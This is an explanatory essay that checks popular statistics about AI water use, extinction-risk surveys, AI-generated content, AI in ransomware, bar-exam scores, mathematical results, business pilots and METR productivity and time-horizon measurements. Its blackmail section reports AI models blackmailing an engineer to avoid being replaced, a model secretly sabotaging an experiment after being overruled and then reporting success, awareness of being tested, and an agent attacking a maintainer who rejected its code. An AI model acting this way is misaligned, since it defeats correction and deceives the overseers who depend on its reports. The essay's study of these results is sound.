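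Masley has sometimes overstated Ren's change of mind. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment (2026), he said that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". Ren has withdrawn the statistic as a description of current systems but has not conceded that it was wrong in 2024.

Google made a boundary error when it announced that a Gemini prompt used 0.26 ml of water, "orders of magnitude" less than earlier estimates of up to 50 ml. Ren objected that Google had counted only water used in the data centre, while his 50 ml included water used at power stations. Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, conceded that Google should have phrased the comparison better. At the American average, generating the 0.24 Wh of electricity for a prompt takes another 0.75 ml, which brings Google's figure to about 1 ml. Ren's highest estimate is about 50 times that, rather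 than the 190 times implied by Google's comparison.

Koomey told WIRED that he increasingly favours leaving power stations' water use out of data centres' totals, because people rarely count it when they discuss other industries. That would make comparisons between data centres and golf courses fairer. It would not help with the popular comparison between a prompt and a hamburger, because the hamburger's total includes water used to grow the cattle's feed.

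### The data centre in Cerrillos

The journalist Karen Hao made the largest of these errors in her 2025 book, *Empire of AI*. She wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. Google had told the government that the site could use 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 litres a year. In an endnote, Hao divided this by 5,097,946 litres, her figure for the residents' use in 2019, which gave a ratio of 1,045.

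Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the residents' annual water total by the number of residents and the days in a year. The result was less than 0.2 litres per person per day for drinking, cooking and washing, but an adult needs at least two litres a day just to drink. He guessed that the total was really in cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each.

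He was right. In a correction that December, Hao (2025) explained that the government document had figures in cubic metres labelled "litros de agua". The residents had used 5,097,946,720 litres, or 159 litres each per day, which is close to the 180 that Masley gives as the Chilean average. The correct ratio was 1.045. Hao had copied the document correctly, so going back to it would not have revealed the mistake, but she accepted that checking whether the figures were plausible would have.

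She also corrected a global projection taken from the paper by Ren and his colleagues. She had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027, but in the paper that is the amount *withdrawn*, most of which power stations return to the river or lake it came from. The amount consumed, meaning evaporated, is about a tenth as much. The new text refers to water use and no longer implies that all of it is fresh.

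Hao and Masley still disagree about the 169 litres a second, which was the most the site could draw. Masley argued that companies apply for enough water to cover the hottest days with every machine running, and normally use much less. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, had a permit for about the same amount and used a fifth of it. On that basis, he estimated that the Chilean site would have added 3% to demand on a municipal system serving 650,000 people. (His yearly total in litres is about a quarter too high, but the share still rounds to 3%.)

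Hao kept the maximum because researchers have not agreed on a discount, so any choice would be speculation, and because companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain for 48% more water for its three data centres there. Masley's example from Oregon partly supports Hao. According to Food & Water Watch, water use at The Dalles nearly tripled between 2017 and 2022, and Google's data centres now account for a quarter of the town's supply.

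"Could use" is accurate for a maximum, but many readers will take the figure as the expected amount, and Hao's corrected sentence does not identify it as a limit. Masley's lower figure depends on a single comparison site. He also combined it with the unit error when he wrote that Hao was off by a factor of 4,500. The document proves a factor of 1,000, and the remaining factor of 4.5 comes from his estimate of how much of its allowance Google would have left unused.

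The choice of comparison matters about as much as the discount. At its maximum, the data centre would have used slightly more water than the residents of Cerrillos, but only about 10% of what the whole municipal system supplied. WIRED considered even the corrected request substantial in a country nearing its fifteenth straight year of drought. Google abandoned the plan after a court ordered it to reconsider how climate change might affect the aquifer, so nobody will know how much water the site would have used.

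## How sound are the most repeated numbers about AI risk?

Many numbers about AI risk are based on opinions, forecasts or behaviour in staged tests, so they are harder to check than figures for water use, which can be metered. Four claims have circulated widely: that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction, that AI will generate 90% of online content by 2026, that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI, and that AI models resort to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

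### Half of AI researchers

The extinction claim comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, run by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the summer of 2022, the group emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Two of the survey's results could be the source of the claim.

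For one question, respondents assumed that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for that outcome was 5%, but 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero. For another question, respondents estimated the chance that humans will fail to control AI and that this will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%, so at least half of those who answered gave 10% or more.

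By May 2023, AI Impacts had listed ten publications that cited the survey, five of them in *The New York Times*. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin called the claim untrue and named the physicist Max Tegmark, the technology critic Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari among those who had repeated it.

Only 162 people answered the question about control, so in that version "half of AI researchers" means about 81 people. Those 162 still represent the whole group of respondents, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points, because they were given the question at random. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she assigned many of the questions this way to keep the survey short. For the question with five outcomes, which 559 people answered, the margin is about four points.

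The people who never replied are a bigger problem. The 48% amounts to about 268 people. If none of the people who didn't reply agreed with them, the true share of everyone invited would be 6%, and if all of them did, it would be 93%. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range takes evidence about who didn't reply.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not respond when AI Impacts invited her to take part in a larger survey in 2023. She told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that she ignores emails from strangers asking for more work, and guessed that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. The survey also covered no AI ethics conferences, which she considers top venues.

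Grace's best evidence comes from the same 2023 survey. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and she paid participants so that people without strong views would reply too. Respondents who had thought little or nothing about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. The median therefore can't be explained by worried people being more eager to take part. Seniority also made little difference, which answers part of Mitchell's objection.

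Grace also argues that few respondents can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction, because 95% of them finished the 2023 survey. This argument is weaker for the original number, which came from the 2022 survey, because only 73% finished that one.

### What the larger survey found

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to authors from six publication venues, and 2,778 replied (a 15% response rate). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of both surveys.

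| Outcome | Year | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", such as extinction | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | Not given |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | At least 50% |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same as the second outcome, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 41% |

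The question about control should have produced lower answers than the more general one, because losing control is only one way that AI could cause a disaster, but its median was twice as high in both years. A small change in answers can double the median, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them choose 10% or more. In 2023, 47% did so on the general question and 51% on the one about control, a gap small enough for chance to explain.

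"Half" was therefore a fair reading of the 2022 survey and is a little high for most of the 2023 questions. The word "extinction" is harder to defend, because all the questions included other terrible outcomes. Grace acknowledges that calling the results a "risk of extinction" can mislead, and some respondents wrote that they had something other than extinction in mind. More accurately, 38 to 51% of the researchers who answered in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

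AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

### One in fifty or one in thirty million

Answers to questions like these can depend enormously on how the question is asked. In a 2023 report by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, before asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

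The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer was closer to what people believed, and many of them may have had no particular number in mind until someone asked.

Grace doubts that AI researchers would shift nearly as much. She argues that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole percentage would put 0 or 1, and she finds it hard to see how they would arrive at 5. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. This argument is weaker, since people who already find the risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

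The wording of a question also affects researchers' answers. In the 2023 survey, some were given a probability and asked for a date, while others were given dates and asked for probabilities. Machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years according to the first group's answers, and within 34 years according to the second group's. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for an even chance moved from 2047 to 2116. These effects are large for people who work with probabilities, but far smaller than a factor of 600,000.

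Other groups have given lower estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's original study, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, gave 0.38%. A 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers found a median estimate of 2% for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

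The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its newest panel in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which includes disasters far short of extinction but excludes a future in which people survive without any power. A newspaper that printed this 10% next to the 10% from 2022 would seem to have found confirmation, but the experts were asked different questions, and the newer estimate assumes rapid progress.

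### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly supported him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described the online panic that followed and compared Hubinger's estimate with others. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, has said 10 to 20%, and Elon Musk has said as much as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

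Hubinger's claim is much stronger than the survey's. He meant extinction within ten years, while the survey questions also covered other disasters and set either a 100-year deadline or none. Amodei's 25% could include outcomes in which no one dies. Putting such numbers in one range, as reporters did with the 1% and 13% figures for the internet, mixes claims about different things.

A personal estimate also doesn't show how many experts share it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99% and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at effectively zero, so a journalist can find a prominent person to support almost any number. Audiences are no more representative. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard answered an adapted version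 of the AI Impacts question, and their median was between 40 and 60%.

Hubinger's estimate still deserves attention because he works on the problem and has seen Anthropic's plans for it. Axios reports that he thinks the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. That claim is more informative than the percentage because outsiders can ask Anthropic whether it is true.

### 90% of online content by 2026

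In 2022 the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, published a report on deepfakes. One sentence cited unnamed experts who estimated that "as much as 90%" of online content "may be synthetically generated" by 2026. Pierznik (2022) noted in *We’re all dinosaurs and the asteroid is already in sight* that the report drew on other books and articles, so Europol was passing on someone else's estimate.

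Writers soon dropped the qualifications. Harrison's *Experts: 90% of Online Content Will Be AI-Generated by 2026*, published by Futurism, quoted the sentence correctly, but its headline replaced "may" with "will" and omitted "as much as". Stealth Optional's *The Internet will be 90% AI-generated content by 2026, claim experts* did the same. Kahlert's *Less is more, but it's already all 'too much'* (2023) attributed the prediction to Europol itself, and EMARKETER's *Navigating the AI content boom* credited it to a Europol "study". Europol was thus credited with a number it had not calculated, as the EIA had been with an estimate of the internet's electricity use.

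A reader challenged ZINE, a newsletter that had repeated the figure, and its author traced the figure through Futurism to Europol. He had thought the number exaggerated, but considered Europol "not a shabby source". He stopped there, one step short of the figure's origin, which is an easy mistake to make when a source is respectable.

The forecast is also vague. Europol defined synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated" with AI, which could include a photo that a phone's software has brightened. "Online content" might mean the number of items, the amount of data or the time people spend looking at it. "As much as 90%" is only an upper limit, so a share of 20% would also fit the forecast.

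Now that 2026 is nearly over, the best comparison for the 90% figure is with written articles. The company Graphite found that AI now writes about as many online articles as humans do, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). That is a share of about 50%, or one AI article for every human one, whereas a 90% share would mean nine for every human one.

Even that result covers only one kind of content, and AI's share of new articles can be much higher than its share of all articles online. Suppose the web held ten years' worth of articles, all written by humans, when AI began to produce half of all new ones, and the total published each year stayed the same. Two years later, AI would have written one year's worth out of twelve, or 8%. AI's share of what people read could be different from both figures, because many articles have hardly any readers.

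The popular version of the forecast was therefore wrong about articles. But the Europol report came out months before ChatGPT, when many readers would have thought even 50% absurd. Someone who dismissed the whole idea because the number was badly sourced would also have been surprised.

### 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, includes the claim in its subtitle, "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven". Two of the four authors were at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

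The paper covered more than 2,800 incidents, and its main finding was worded differently from the subtitle. It attributed 80.83% of ransomware events in 2024 to "threat actors utilizing AI", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, which reprints part of a report by The Register. That wording describes the attackers, so an attack could count even if AI played no part in it. If a gang carried out 100 attacks and once asked a chatbot to translate a ransom note, all 100 would count as attacks by a group that uses AI, although AI helped with only one.

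An MIT Sloan blog post then said that 80% of ransomware attacks "now use artificial intelligence". Rosenquist (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, repeated the claim to security professionals. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, went further, writing that AI had "powered" more than 2,272 attacks and that criminals were deploying AI agents that could run whole campaigns by themselves. The shift in meaning began in the paper's own subtitle, so a reporter who checked only the first page would have found support for the stronger claim.

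Even the weaker claim had little support. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many ransomware gangs, objected that the paper listed almost every major gang as using AI without giving evidence. It also described Emotet as driven by AI, although that malware had not existed for years. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* adds that specialists could not tell how the researchers had decided whether AI was involved. Reporting the figure to two decimal places doesn't make up for that missing explanation.

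MIT Sloan removed the paper and gave the blog post a more neutral title. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that another expert, Marcus Hutchins, laughed at the paper's methods. Beaumont thought the paper resembled marketing. Safe Security had an obvious interest in alarming figures, but as with Mills and the coal group, that alone does not show that anyone deliberately inflated the number.

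Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's own sweeping claim that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing". His reason was that firms that investigate break-ins kept finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and devices that nobody had updated. Those findings were good evidence about how attacks began at the time, but they can't rule out that criminals used AI for other steps, such as writing messages to victims, and they are weak evidence about later years.

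Europol gives AI a larger role in its 2026 annual assessment of online crime. It names AI, along with encryption and proxies (services that hide a user's location), as a key driver of the growing scale and sophistication of the threat, according to Digital Watch's *Europol’s IOCTA 2026 shows growing cyber threats across Europe’s digital landscape* (2026). Europol's judgement is about a trend and doesn't measure the share of ransomware attacks that involve AI.

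We can't work out that share from financial losses either. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, more than twice the 2022 figure, but that total includes every kind of online fraud, with or without AI. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, so they clearly think AI will make a difference. But even if AI is someday involved in 80% of attacks, that won't make the claim about 2024 correct.

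### Blackmail in 96% of trials

The 96% figure comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers invented a company and gave AI models business goals, confidential information and the ability to send email. *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving, and they blackmailed executives* explains that the models then received messages suggesting they were under threat. The setup discouraged them from discussing the threat with colleagues and gave them a chance to reach their goals by misbehaving. In an earlier version of the test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair if he replaced it.

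A chart in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* shows how often five models chose blackmail: Claude Opus 4 in 96% of trials, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80% each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The chart's title describes these rates as "simulated". In a passage quoted by the programmer Willison, Anthropic wrote that models misbehaved when it was "the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals".

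Early coverage mostly kept these conditions. Fortune (2025) explained that all the models had faced the same test, although it called DeepSeek-R1's 79% the lowest rate when the chart covered only five of the 16 models tested. The 96% figure becomes misleading when people leave out the test and say that AI models blackmail people 96% of the time.

The general rate is the conditional rate multiplied by how often the conditions arise. If one conversation in a million put a model in a situation like the one Anthropic tested, the overall rate of attempted blackmail would be 0.96 in a million. Even that rate would lead to about 960 attempts a day if there were a billion conversations a day. Nobody can calculate the real rate, because nobody knows how often such situations arise.

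The conditional rate also changes with the model and the instructions. *From 8B to Frontier*, a 2026 study, tested 22 models in three scenarios (blackmail, espionage and murder) under five sets of instructions, ranging from a safety reminder to explicit permission. It found that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to have largely eliminated the behaviour in their latest models. Anthropic has also reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test. Quoting 96% for today's models therefore repeats the mistake of applying an old energy intensity figure to a new network.

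### Why such tests are still worth running

Like a car crash test, Anthropic's experiment is useful for showing what happens in a particular situation, but it doesn't estimate how often that situation occurs. It showed that models from several companies would do something their developers had tried to prevent, while acknowledging that it was unethical. Developers can also run the same scenario on a new model to see whether their training has helped.

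The follow-up *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports such rates more carefully. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues built new simulations and ran each one 20 times per model. In one, a model works as the main research agent on a project at an AI company. The project leader has overruled the model's objection to an experiment, and the experiment is about to start.

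Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these it replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project leader asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted secretly once. The other ten models never did, though all of them sometimes interfered and told the team.

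With only 20 runs, these rates are imprecise. Eleven out of 20 is 55%, but the true rate in that scenario could plausibly be from 34% to 74%. A model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to 16%. Lynch and colleagues also warn against using these results to rank models, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and tailored the details to the models they were working with, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another model might do worse in a scenario designed around it.

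In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro also raised the possibility that it was being tested. It sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or it might treat the scenario as fiction and act out the story, so a simulated rate could be too low or too high.

At least one real case resembles the simulations. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code that an autonomous AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him to accept it.

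## How sound are the most repeated numbers about AI capability?

Some of the best-known numbers about AI capability made AI look much better than it was, and others made it look much worse. This happened even though capability should be easier to check than extinction risk, since an exam has a score and a proof is either valid or not.

### The top 10% of test takers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists a score of 298 out of 400, about the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, scored 213, about the 10th percentile.

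A percentile depends on which test-takers the score is compared with, and OpenAI did not identify them. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of GPT-4's percentile. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The only explanation he found was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had given GPT-4 the test. They had used a chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts online come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

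Most people who take the exam in February have failed it before. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median February score was about 264, compared with 282 in July, when roughly three-quarters of candidates nationally are first-timers. On the July chart, GPT-4 falls to the 68th percentile.

Martínez then estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-timers alone. He assumed that their scores follow a bell curve around the official mean of 287.6, and worked out the spread from New York's pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so GPT-4 was about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, at the 62nd percentile. About 31% of first-timers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Of those who pass, GPT-4 therefore beat (62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31), or 45%. (His abstract gives 48%, which is the figure in his table for a score of 300.)

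| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-timers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-timers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The essay scores are also doubtful. The graders were lawyers on the research team, with no training in marking the exam and no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's essays with sample answers from Maryland that had passed but whose scores were unknown. At first, they also knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

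When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right, almost exactly the original result. But its percentile on the same questions varied widely with the prompt. It fell to the 70th percentile of July candidates when he gave it only a bare instruction, and rose to the 95th when he added worked examples.

The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* Their paper had mainly compared GPT-4 with the average candidate, whom GPT-4 did beat. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5, which Martínez put at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. That made the gain 60 percentile points in his comparison, compared with 80 in OpenAI's. But the "top 10%" claim was wrong if taken to mean the top 10% of a typical group of candidates, let alone of practising lawyers.

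### New materials and old theorems

In 2024 a doctoral student at MIT reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* that scientists at a large company had discovered 44% more new materials when they used an AI tool. The paper drew wide press coverage and praise from prominent economists. It did not name the company, so readers could not check the figures with it. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data. The 44% figure is therefore unsupported, like the consultancy's claim that AI could cut emissions by 5 to 10%, and is not evidence either way about whether AI helps scientists find materials.

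In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind more than a thousand of them. A website run by the mathematician Thomas Bloom listed the problems as open, but Bloom explained within days that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained solutions. That was useful, but it was not what the executive had announced, and he deleted the post.

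Any conclusion that AI could not solve such problems was soon out of date. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). On 1 August the company announced ten more advances, including solutions to three other Erdős problems. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that by December, AI or people working closely with it had solved dozens of open problems. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved in November.

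A false report came seven months before a true one of the same kind. Bloom's correction showed that GPT-5 had not solved those ten problems, but it was weak evidence about what the next model would do.

Accurate reports also contain numbers that are easy to misquote. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of them, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. The claim "AI solves 372 open problems" therefore overstates the number of full solutions by more than half. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its model fully solved about 6% of them. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but the lower rate does not mean the model got worse, because the rate depends on which problems the company chooses. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the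 proofs and repaired 14 others, leaving 355 as first published.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

The most popular number among sceptics of AI in business comes from *The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) of Project NANDA, a group that grew out of MIT and builds infrastructure for AI agents. They interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects.

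The paper states the result as three different claims: 95% of organisations get "zero return", 5% of pilots extract "millions in value", and 5% of custom tools reach production. Its chart shows the share of organisations that reached each stage, which doesn't exactly support any of these claims.

| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Custom or task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
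| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Successes as a share of pilots | 80% | 25% |

The 95% therefore includes the 40% of organisations that never looked at a custom tool and another 40% that looked at one but never tried it. Among organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75% for custom tools and about 20% for general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

The study also defined success strictly. Users or executives had to describe a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, and according to an appendix, the researchers measured returns six months after the pilot. But they found that large companies took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so a tool on a normal schedule at such a company could count as a failure simply because it was not yet in full use. A tool that saved everyone a little time might never count as a success.

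The sample was also small. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it represents two or three of them. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 16%, and this sample included only organisations that had agreed to talk. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the figures "directionally accurate".

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with either 5% or 25%. They write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%, which would put the overall rate between 33% and 67%. But their table labels the same figures "% of Deployments", and since the two add up to 100%, they may instead be the share of deployed tools that came from each group.

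Project NANDA stood to gain from a low success rate. The report attributes the failures to tools that do not learn, recommends agents that do, and names NANDA as part of the infrastructure those agents will need. But a 75% failure rate would have supported the same argument, although the headline would have been less striking.

### 19% slower

AI sceptics' other favourite number came from a much better study. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

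The random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers, those projects and the tools of early 2025. People kept quoting the result as a general fact about AI and programming after the tools had changed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more). Tasks took the new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. In February, METR (2026) called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup and started to redesign the study.

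The main difficulty was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the work from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If he submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving will be 10%. METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low because of this kind of selection.

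Bowley still found posts claiming that new METR research showed an 18% productivity boost. The posts used the result from ten developers and left out METR's warning. They also got the arithmetic slightly wrong, because finishing each task in 18% less time means completing 22% more tasks in the same time.

Asking people how much AI helps them has the opposite problem. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back to March 2025, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times. METR was then running a trial that found a slowdown, although the trial's participants were different people with different jobs. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group surveyed, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

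Output statistics are also inconclusive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies researchers' total output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. Even on Kwa's assumptions, productivity did not rise eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

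### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR also produces one of the most reposted charts in AI. It shows each model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

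Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who called METR's benchmark "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". People often share the chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work, which is a broader claim than METR's measurements cover.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

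chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

To see what this means for reliability, suppose a model has a horizon of 27 hours and succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long. (The fifth is an assumption for illustration.) Then b is about 0.86, and the curve gives these lengths:

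| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.1 hours |
| 99% | 8 minutes |

The last row is extrapolated from the formula. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. But an employer who wants work done unattended cares most about the higher success rates at the bottom of the table.

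The 27 hours is how long such a task takes a person. A model might finish it in an afternoon, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a model does not have an even chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

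The human times come from people who were new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day of a contract. Someone who already knew the project would usually be faster, so a task rated at 27 hours on METR's scale may take a regular employee much less time. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result.

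Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure that gap. He estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on a general index of capability, then compared them with the lengths of research tasks that the models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison is a good reason not to apply the chart to everyday research, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR expects horizons to range over "several orders of magnitude" across all valuable work, and a factor of 33 is well within that range.

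### When the models outgrow the test

The estimates are less certain than the chart's smooth trend suggests. In January, METR (2026) recalculated the trend with a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of how long horizons had taken to double since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over two years, the old estimate would mean 21-fold growth and the new one 48-fold. The new estimate was just inside the old one's range of 129 to 211 days.

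In March METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, this cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. In April Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because the best models were failing too few of its tasks for METR to locate the 50% point on the curve accurately.

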